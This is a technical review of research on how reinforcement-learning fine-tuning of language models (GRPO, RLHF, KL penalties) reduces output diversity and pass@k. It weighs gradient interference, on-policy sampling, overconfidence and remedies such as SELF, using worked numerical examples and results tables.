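Before training, they saved four of the base model's responses to each training problem. After a training step, they recorded how much the log-probability of these saved responses had changed. They summarised the changes in two numbers:

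$$\Delta^{+}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\log\pi(y^{+}|x')\big],\qquad \|\Delta\|=\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\log\pi(y|x'))^2\big]$$

The first is the average change for saved correct responses, $y^+$, so a negative value means that a step made old correct solutions less likely. The second measures churn as the average squared change for all saved responses, right or wrong.

They used these numbers because the gradients themselves were too expensive to compare. If no advantage is larger than $C$, the side-effect formula for language models puts a lower bound on the size of the gradient dot product $K$:

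$$\frac{|\Delta\log\pi(y'|x')|}{\eta\,C}\le|K|$$

A large change therefore implies a large dot product.

In the 1.5B model, pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Over the same period $\|\Delta\|$ grew and $\Delta^+$ fell. The other two models followed the same pattern. The table gives the final scores in percent. SELF is the remedy Nguyen and colleagues propose. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year.

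| Model and benchmark | Pass@1: base | GRPO | SELF | Largest $k$: base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 9.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Minerva | 16.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
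| Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 59.7 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Qwen 7B, Minerva | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3B, AIME 2024 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3B, AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 48.2 | 25.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3B, Minerva | 8.3 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

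GRPO raised pass@1 in all twelve rows and lowered the score at the largest $k$ in all but two, the 7B model on AIME 2024 and the Llama model on Minerva. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 1.5B model's fall from 75.9 to 67.8 is a difference of two or three problems. The Qwen models were limited to 3,072 tokens per response, and Yang's results suggest that this limit can distort such comparisons in either direction.

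The clearest sign of narrowing is that the Qwen models almost stopped writing code during training. Initially, they answered some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Before training, the ordinary-language answers were more accurate on AIME and MATH-500, but the code answers were more accurate on Minerva. Pass@1 on Minerva still rose, from 16.8% to 24.0% in the 1.5B model. The switch hurt results only at large $k$, where having a second method matters most.

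These results are good evidence that training on one problem affects others. At 64 prompts per step, 500 steps cover 32,000 prompts, less than one pass through the training problems, so most of the change in the saved responses must have come from steps on other problems. The model never trains on the test benchmark problems, so any loss there must come through shared parameters. Whether the harm grows because gradients become more similar is still an open question.

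### Winner-take-all and ray interference

Nguyen and colleagues combine this interference with on-policy sampling to explain which problems the model gets worse at. A response contributes to training in proportion to how often the model produces it, so problems the base model often solves supply most of the reward signal, and problems it rarely solves supply almost none. If 1% of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model's answers to the hard one, which rarely supplies a reward signal that could reverse those changes.

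Their reward function complicates the last step. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the required box earned −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer earned −1. If four of eight responses give a boxed wrong answer and four give none, each boxed answer has an advantage of about 0.94. Hard problems could therefore produce a strong signal that favours wrong answers in the right format.

They call the outcome "winner-take-all", a term from Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*. That paper analyses a very small learner with two situations and two actions, A and B. Action A earns a reward in the first situation and B in the second. The learner has one private parameter for each situation and one shared parameter, a general preference for A over B. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in each situation, and write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and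 $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Under on-policy training the two probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot J_1=v_1\,(2v_1-v_2),\qquad \dot J_2=v_2\,(2v_2-v_1)$$

The first term in each bracket is the gain from training on that situation, and the second is the loss caused by training on the other. If $J_1=0.1$ and $J_2=0.5$, then $J_2$ rises at a rate of 0.10, while $J_1$ falls at 0.006 because the loss caused by training on the stronger skill exceeds its own gain.

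Ray interference occurs only when progress on one skill hurts the other and the learner produces its own training data, so that a skill with a low success rate generates little signal. In this example, the gradients of $J_1$ and $J_2$ always have a cosine of −0.5. When Schaul and colleagues trained the same learner on labelled examples, neither skill stalled, even though the cosine was still −0.5.

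In this model the decline in $J_1$ is temporary, which does not fit well with the account of Nguyen and colleagues. Once $J_2$ is close to 1, its gradient vanishes and $J_1$ starts to recover, though very slowly. With $J_1$ at 0.05 and $J_2$ at 1, the recovery rate is 0.0045, about a twentieth of the rate at which $J_2$ had been rising. A 500-step run might end before $J_1$ recovers. With a finite number of samples, a skill that has become rare enough might also never produce a success to learn from.

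The other feature is the sign. Winner-take-all requires opposed gradients for the two right actions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues argue that gradients become more alike. Both can be true of the same learner if they refer to different gradients. The gradients for choosing *A* in the two situations have a cosine of +0.5, because both push the shared parameter in the same direction. The gradients for choosing the *right* action have a cosine of −0.5, because the right actions differ. So similar gradients can produce winner-take-all only if problems that the model represents similarly need different responses.

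### Do larger changes mean more similar gradients?

The bound above shows that a large change implies a large dot product, but a dot product also grows when gradients get longer. Suppose a model chooses between two responses with a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. If a response has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the two scores is $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$, which has length $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. When $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the gradient becomes five times as long. An otherwise identical training step then changes the response's log-probability by five times as much, and the squared change is 25 times as large, even though the angle between the gradients is the same.

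This is a serious problem for the inference because Nguyen and colleagues report that the saved correct solutions they measured became less likely during training, so longer gradients would be expected for those solutions. A language model applies a softmax at every token, so this effect could occur many times within one solution. We don't know how much of the growth in $\|\Delta\|$ it explains, but it could explain all of it.

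Advantages also change during training. In a group of eight with a single correct response, that response has an advantage of about 2.5, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.35. The constant $C$ accounts for the largest possible advantage but not for changes in the typical one. The learning rate was constant, so it can't be the cause. Ren and Sutherland's version of the bound, described earlier, divides by the sizes of these other factors. Recording the length of each saved response's gradient would have been a partial check and wouldn't have required storing the gradients themselves.

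In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the growing changes as a sign that the gradients of different examples are becoming linearly dependent, reasoning that the kernel has the same rank as the matrix of gradients. The two ranks are equal, but larger kernel entries don't lower them, as the earlier example of gradients ten times as long showed. Exact rank is also a poor measure here. With at most about 160,000 saved responses and 1.5 billion parameters, the gradients could all be linearly independent and still lie close to a single direction, which only an effective rank or a set of cosines would show.

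GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping to limit probability changes. The share of changes that exceeded this limit stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the saved responses. This resembles what Tang and Berseth found for PPO in simulated robots, and it confirms that churn outside the batch grew. The result is ambiguous in the same way, since a response with a longer gradient crosses the limit sooner.

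### Why did correct solutions become less likely?

If the gradients of correct solutions to different problems point in similar directions, rewarding one solution should make the others more likely. Nguyen and colleagues observed the opposite, so their explanation must include something besides similarity. There are at least three candidates.

**Penalties.** GRPO lowers the probability of below-average responses as well as raising that of above-average ones, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. Adding the same amount to every dot product therefore changes nothing. With rewards of 1 and 0, the effect of one group on a saved response is approximately

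$$\Delta\log\pi(y'|x')\approx\eta\,\frac{q(1-q)}{s}\,\big(\bar K_{+}-\bar K_{-}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the share of correct responses in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $\bar K_+$ and $\bar K_-$ are the saved response's average dot products with the group's correct and wrong responses. The saved response becomes less likely whenever $\bar K_-$ is larger than $\bar K_+$, even if both are large.

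Suppose two of eight responses are correct. If the saved solution's gradient has an average dot product of 0.90 with the gradients of the correct responses and 0.92 with those of the wrong ones, the solution's log-probability changes by $-0.008\,\eta$. If the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, it changes by $-0.16\,\eta$, 20 times as much, even though the gradients are far less similar overall. Under GRPO, a general rise in similarity can't by itself cause interference, which depends on how similarity differs between correct and wrong responses.

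**Redistribution among correct solutions.** The log-probability of a correct solution is the log of the model's success rate on the problem plus the log of that solution's share of the correct responses. If the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the first term rises by 0.41. If the saved solution's share falls to a tenth of what it was, the second term falls by 2.3. The saved solution is then much less likely even though the model solves the problem more often, so a falling $\Delta^+$ can reflect a change of style with no loss of ability.

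Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run and found that a more negative $\Delta^+$ went with a larger fall in pass@128. They treat interference as a key cause of the fall, but the correlation gives limited support for this. Both quantities reflect how likely correct responses have become, so some correlation would be expected whatever had made those responses less likely.

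The most promising explanation links the penalties to the switch from code to ordinary language. Ordinary-language attempts succeeded more often than code on the training problems, so training would reward ordinary language and penalise code on many problems at once. A correct code solution to a different problem would also become less likely, because its style makes its gradient similar to those of the penalised attempts. This similarity is harmful because the style was wrong for the other problems.

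*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models how such a direction can become dominant. It treats each problem's preference between two answers as the sum of a private parameter and a shared one, weighted by a coupling $\lambda$. With $N$ training problems, each private parameter receives $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them.

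For the choice of style, suppose that 600 of 1,000 problems push towards ordinary language and 400 towards code, all with equal strength, and that $\lambda=0.1$. For a problem that does better with code, its own parameter pushes towards code with a relative strength of $1/1000$, or 0.001, while the shared parameter pushes towards ordinary language with a strength of $0.1^2\times(0.6-0.4)$, or 0.002. The model therefore shifts to ordinary language on this problem, even though the problem's own rewards favour code. This happens with weak, constant coupling and requires no increase in gradient similarity.

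Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is better causal evidence than any of the language-model studies provide. However, the rewards came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, so they reinforced whatever the model already preferred. In RLVR, rewards depend on a correct answer, which counteracts this. Ding also found that the kernel measured before training underestimated how often collapse would occur. One reason was that training weakened a second, protective coupling between problems, rather than raising similarity in general.

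Gradient directions shared across samples need not have to do with style, and gradients from different samples may also oppose each other. Barakat and colleagues measured negative cosines between the gradients of easy and hard problems, so training on one kind would directly harm performance on the other.

### Which problems lose?

Hard problems got easier on average after ProRL's training, but Yang found that the model got worse at some of them. This is much more selective than the broad damage to hard problems one might expect if models failed to tell problems apart. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems at the same rate, 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Among 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, ProRL's model never solved 44%, while its success rate on the rest rose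 by a median factor of seven. The 44% overstates the damage, because a problem whose success rate had stayed at 1 in 128 would also score zero about 37% of the time.

The loss at large $k$ came from about 3% of the problems, on which the trained models mostly repeated a single wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with winner-take-all as a general rule about easy and hard problems. Interference could still play a role, because some hard problems could be strongly coupled to the problems that drive training while others are barely coupled to them.

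Yang's experiment on nine of these problems is evidence that a change of strategy isn't the whole explanation. Yang gave ProRL's model the opening of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue. This should have helped if the model had only stopped choosing the right approach. None of 288 attempts succeeded with the first 128 tokens, and 17% succeeded with the first 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution. On these problems the model had come to favor a wrong conclusion, not just a different way of starting.

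Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds the loss in problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but would probably solve at least once in 256 attempts. Zhou argues that groups without a correct response provide no corrective signal, while updates on other prompts shift the shared parameters. This explanation is close to that of Nguyen and colleagues, but it requires only that problems be coupled and does not require the coupling to grow.

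### Does SELF test the explanation?

SELF stands for Selective Examples with Low-likelihood and Forward-KL. For each problem, the model first generates a greedy response by taking the most likely token at every step. If that response is correct, SELF leaves the problem out of reward training so that easy problems can't dominate training. SELF also adds a penalty that keeps the model likely to produce the base model's responses.

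SELF looks like a good method for preserving coverage. At the largest $k$, it beat GRPO in all twelve rows of the table and the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was only slightly worse than GRPO's overall, lower in seven rows and higher in five.

The method is a weak test of the explanation because it changes two things at once, and Nguyen and colleagues compare it only with plain GRPO, which has neither change. Another study suggests that the choice of problems could account for much of the effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems for which all eight sampled responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks, without any penalty for diverging from the base model. They used rewards of 1 and −1 without GRPO's normalisation, so an all-wrong group still produced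 a training signal.

Zhou does nearly the opposite, applying ordinary GRPO only to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts and keeping the model close to its starting point on the rest. Zhou also reports better pass@1 and coverage than GRPO. Because the two remedies train on opposite sets of problems, they can't both work by removing the same harmful problems. They might both work by reducing how far the model drifts on problems it could once solve.

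SELF reduced $\|\Delta\|$ and made $\Delta^+$ less negative, which Nguyen and colleagues present as support for their account. But SELF's penalty is essentially a loss for imitating the base model's responses, and $\Delta^+$ measures the log-probability of the base model's correct responses, so SELF trains directly on something very close to the measure. An informative comparison would test the filter alone, the penalty alone and both together, and would also track cosines. It could also include a churn penalty such as C-CHAIN, which targets changes outside the batch without holding the model to its old responses.

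### The claim about reverse KL

Many RLVR recipes penalize the trained model $\pi$ for moving away from the base model $\pi_b$, usually with the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_b)$ over the trained model's responses. SELF uses the forward KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_b/\pi)$ over the base model's responses.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that reverse KL can't prevent the narrowing because it hardly penalises a model for abandoning a response. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the base model uses each of two strategies half the time. If training reduces one to 1%, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If training reduces it to 0.01%, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL rises to 3.91. As the strategy's probability approaches zero, the reverse KL levels off, while the forward KL grows without limit.

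However, they never tested the claim. Their GRPO runs used no KL penalty, so the results show that narrowing happens without reverse KL but not whether reverse KL would stop it.

Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a small reverse KL penalty and found about the same pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 with the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that pass@k declined both with reverse KL and with no KL term, and that reverse KL did even worse on problems unlike the training data. The trained models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL or a symmetric alternative improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The paper's method also treats easy and hard problems differently, so, as with SELF, the gain can't be credited to the divergence alone. In Yang's runs, weakening the penalty tenfold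 barely moved the point at which the base model overtook the trained one.

In theory, however, reinforcement learning could increase coverage. Zhou points out that if training found the exact optimum of the reward with a reverse KL penalty, the odds of success would rise by the same factor on every problem. With a factor of 10, a problem solved 1% of the time would be solved about 9% of the time. Real training misses this optimum because it uses few samples and the model shares parameters between problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise links the collapse under reverse KL to models that can't represent the ideal distribution.

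Which problems the penalty applies to may matter as much as its direction. Zhou's remedy applies reverse KL, in the sense used here, only to the problems most at risk, where it preserved rare correct solutions that plain GRPO lost.

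## What else reduces the diversity of fine-tuned language models?

A model's answers to a prompt can become more alike even if it trains on no other prompt. Reinforcement learning favours answers that the model already gives often, random sampling pushes it towards some answers over others, and training on data with little variety makes its answers less varied. None of these causes requires the gradients of different prompts to be similar. How much they explain depends on what "diversity" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

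### Three meanings of diversity

| Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Varied answers to one prompt | Sample many responses to the same prompt and compare them |
| Varied strategies across prompts | Compare responses to different prompts, or count how often each method appears |
| Problems solvable in $k$ tries | Pass@k at large $k$ |

Variety within a prompt, variety across prompts, and pass@k can change separately. For example, a model might solve half of its problems with code and half with algebra, but always repeat the same correct solution to a given problem. Its strategies would vary across prompts and its pass@k would be perfect, even though its answers to any one prompt would not vary.

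In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7B model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward is another model's prediction of what people would prefer. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured variety among summaries of the same post by comparing all 16, and variety across posts by comparing one summary from each.

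RLHF greatly reduced variety among summaries of the same post, measured by distinct word sequences and by the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It reduced variety among summaries of different posts only slightly. RLHF made no meaningful difference to a third measure, how often summaries contradict or imply one another.

Kirk and colleagues also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model. This did not reduce variety across posts, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the drop. However, picking the best of 16 can make a summary at most 16 times as likely as it was under the imitation-trained model, and reinforcement learning has no such limit.

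### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through each stage of fine-tuning. They used 13 versions of the 7B model in Olmo 3, an open family of language models with published training data. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, creative writing and contested opinions.

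Three of their four measures resemble those of Kirk and colleagues. The fourth, the Vendi score, estimates how many different responses a sample effectively contains. It applies the entropy formula for effective rank to the similarities between the responses' embeddings.

The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

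| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct started from the Think version that came out of that stage and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which recovered about 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, but acknowledge that retraining a model that had already lost variety may also have helped.

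If narrow data cause the loss of diversity, the same algorithm should reduce diversity less when the data are broader. Broader data shouldn't help if gradients simply grow more alike as training goes on. The Olmo results favour the first explanation, but they don't rule out a combination, because narrow data could also make gradients more alike.

The RL-Zero models may have lost very little variety because reinforcement learning changed them little in any respect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. The amount of variety lost also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. For Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

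The variety of responses to a prompt can be only weakly related to coverage. On the same benchmark, GSM8K, the Vendi score for Think and Instruct fell to about 1.3, which means their 16 responses were equivalent to little more than one distinct response. All the models still solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts.

Think models reason at length before they answer, and this format might restrict their answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on a coding benchmark, but on almost every task the final answers became no more varied. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and not in the reasoning format. They measured variety only in the final answers, so the test can't show whether the reasoning itself had become less varied.

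Some of the variety was lost because the models gave fewer wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct responses alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop in variety remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the coding test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test.

### When one view becomes the default

A model's outputs can also narrow across prompts when its training data always favour the same side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use "default collapse" for a model concentrating on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. They distinguish this from steerability loss, where a model becomes worse at taking another perspective when told to.

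Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of three models, each towards one end of one of six scales, and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. DPO and RLHF also produced default collapse. With more training, the models increasingly ignored instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which option matched the requested side.

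A model that gives the same answer whichever side the prompt asks for is treating two different prompts alike, which resembles the failure that Nguyen and colleagues describe. A simpler explanation is that the same side was the target throughout training. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models only to recognise which option matched which side, much of the lost steerability returned and the default mostly stayed the same, so the models could still learn the distinction. The study did not measure gradients, so its results don't show whether the gradients had become more alike.

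### One prompt, two correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers to a single prompt when several answers are equally good. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.2 and wrong answer C with probability 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the expected reward $J$ is 0.8. If each answer has its own logit, or raw score before the softmax, the exact gradient of $J$ for answer $i$'s logit is

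$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability and $r_i$ its reward. One step of size 1 has the following effect.

| Answer | Reward | Old probability | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.600 | +0.12 | 0.641 |
| B | 1 | 0.200 | +0.04 | 0.197 |
| C | 0 | 0.200 | −0.16 | 0.162 |

The ratio of A to B rises from 3 to about 3.25, and B becomes slightly less likely even though it is correct. The update favors A because each answer's gradient includes its own probability as a factor. The model gives A three times as often as B, so A receives three times the credit.

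Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for very small steps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-J)-p_j\,(r_j-J)$$

They argue that the ratio grows exponentially, making collapse onto one answer inevitable. But when the answers are equally correct, the growth slows because $r_i-J$ shrinks as the model stops making mistakes. In the example, when C's probability has fallen to 1%, the ratio is about 10 and B still has a probability of about 9%. The ratio reaches about 31 when C's probability has fallen to 0.1%, which takes roughly ten times as long. Collapse does occur in this simple model, but a short training run might not get far towards it.

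*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for training on sampled answers. If several answers are equally good and one is bad, a model trained with GRPO or the simpler REINFORCE, with small enough steps and no KL penalty, ends up giving the same good answer every time.

The bad answer disappears too, so the model's success rate on the prompt rises to 100%. This mechanism can therefore remove all variety from a model's answers to a prompt without lowering its pass@k on that prompt. It can't directly explain why a model stops solving a problem it used to solve.

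Training on one prompt also reduced diversity in a real language model. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The only requirement was a valid output format, so any name was as good as any other. The original model chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and training it with DPO on its own newly generated responses reduced the variety further.

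The narrowing in this experiment suggests that coupling between different prompts isn't necessary for narrowing to occur. But the experiment used DPO, and its result concerns names and cities, not methods for solving mathematics problems. It also doesn't exclude an effect of similar gradients within a prompt, because responses to the same prompt share parameters.

### Random drift between equally good answers

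The bias towards common answers isn't inevitable. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal update that changes the model's distribution over responses directly, instead of moving its parameters. With rewards of 1 and 0, this update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. In the example above, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B would stay at 3.

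In practice, training estimates each update from a few samples, and Huang and colleagues argue that the resulting noise alone reduces a model's diversity over time. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 0.5, and a noisy update moves the split to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance. The average split is unchanged, but the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Repeated updates therefore lower the entropy on average. Their proof assumes that entropy is concave along the path of each update, which need not hold throughout neural network training.

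Lost diversity is then hard to recover, because on-policy training uses responses sampled from the model and so rarely includes unlikely ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which training makes some responses more likely and others less likely, until valid alternatives almost never appear.

These explanations predict different surviving answers. If the main cause is the extra credit for common answers, the correct answer that was most common at the start should usually survive. If it is sampling noise, the surviving answer should vary between runs, and diversity should fall more slowly when each update uses more samples. If it is coupling between prompts, the surviving answer should depend on which methods succeed on the other training problems. Nguyen and colleagues' models switched from code to ordinary language on many problems at once, which looks more like coupling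 than independent random drift.

### What a KL penalty aims for

A penalty for moving away from a reference model changes what training aims for. With a reverse KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that in common settings this target is itself narrow, so a model can lose its diversity even if training works perfectly.

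When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.99. If the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.001, the better response should be about 22,000 times as likely. This matters most for RLHF, where a reward model gives nearly every response a different score.

In RLVR, correct responses usually earn the same reward, so the exponential factor cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities. With the probabilities above and $\beta=0.1$, the target is 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and almost nothing for C, so the ratio of A to B stays at 3. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty doesn't help rare correct solutions relative to common ones. If the reference model strongly prefers one correct solution, the target keeps that preference.

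But with equal rewards, this target keeps the reference model's preferences among correct answers without strengthening them. It therefore has as much variety among correct answers as the reference model, so the KL argument doesn't explain why an RLVR-trained model has less than its base model. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with a KL penalty also ends with the original proportions among good answers. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation for the ratio holds regardless of KL regularisation, but it holds only if expected reward is the whole objective, which isn't the case with a KL penalty.

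Strengthening the RLHF penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point doesn't always preserve variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased this penalty, summary quality fell, as expected, but so did the variety among summaries of the same post. In theory, variety should have risen, because the starting model is more varied. Training therefore doesn't simply settle at the theoretical optimum.

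GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that a forward KL penalty doesn't necessarily make the target distribution more varied, so Li and colleagues' gains from replacing reverse KL may partly have another cause.

At the theoretical optimum, the answers to a prompt depend only on the reference model and the rewards for that prompt, so adding or removing other training problems should not change them. If it does, the model's shared parameters are keeping it from the optimum.

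### Overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning

A model can lose variety before reinforcement learning begins. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and sampled 100 responses to each test question at different stages of training. Over time, the model gave fewer distinct answers, used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps and wrote responses that were closer in meaning. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k at larger $k$ peaked early and then fell.

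They attribute this to overconfidence, because fine-tuning can push a model to assign ever higher probability to its favourite answer, even on questions where that answer is wrong. The success rate then moves towards 100% on some questions and 0% on others. If $\rho$ is the success rate on a question, the average pass@k satisfies

$$\text{average pass@}k\le 1-\Big[(1-\text{average }\rho)^2+\text{variance of }\rho\Big]^{k/2}$$

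The two sides are equal when $k=2$. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each question on every attempt has a pass@2 of 75%. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 but a pass@2 of 50%, because a second attempt never helps.

Dang and colleagues also show the effect in a linear classifier with 1,000 input features. Its weights keep growing after it has separated the training examples, so its predictions on test examples move towards complete certainty. Pass@1 improves and pass@k falls. The gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its weights is the input, which training doesn't change, so the narrowing happens even though gradient similarity stays constant.

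Training the classifier on some examples changes its predictions for others, so coupling still matters, but the effect doesn't require that coupling to grow. If overconfidence is the main cause of narrowing in language models, their outputs should become less diverse as they fit their training data more closely, even when the cosines between prompts' gradients stay the same.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured how evenly models spread their stories over different genres, places, characters and other features. The better a model fitted its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced the variety further. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning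 data contain a narrow range of stories and that larger models copy this range more faithfully.

### Why do some problems become unsolvable?

The drop in pass@k usually appears on test problems the model never trained on, so an explanation that works within one prompt must also explain how the narrowing spreads to other prompts. For example, Chen and colleagues' overtraining account describes narrowing on a training problem. If one of eight sampled responses to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already makes pass@256 almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

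In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solved to unsolved in 256 attempts.

When a model concentrates on one correct solution to the problem it is being trained on, its pass@256 on that problem doesn't fall. Overtraining can therefore lower pass@256 only through coupling between problems, as in Zhou's explanation, but here the coupling doesn't have to grow.

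### What the remedies imply

Several methods reduce narrowing by changing the objective. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the sampled group. In the example with answers A, B and C, one exact step with this change lowers the ratio of A's probability to B's from 3 to about 1.35, and the two are equally likely by the end of training. In a small grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled in one region, while the modified version found all four.

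This method has no effect on an ordinary mathematics problem if the outcome is the final answer. All correct responses in a group then share one outcome, so dividing their rewards by its frequency raises them equally, and GRPO's normalisation removes the increase. The method's success on tasks with many valid outcomes is therefore evidence only about variety in answers, not in the ways of reaching the same answer.

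GX-Chen and colleagues instead give larger rewards to good responses that the reference model rarely produces. With $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of about 0.11 for B would make A and B equally likely under the target distribution. Their method increased the diversity of outputs from language models and molecule-design models without lowering quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's loss but train it to prefer a rare, good response over a common, poor one. On the invented-person task, they ranked valid responses only by rarity, since all were equally good. Their method produced up to 45.6% more diversity than DPO trained on fresh responses, and up to 30% more than the original model. So even training on a single prompt can make a model's answers more diverse if the objective favours diversity.

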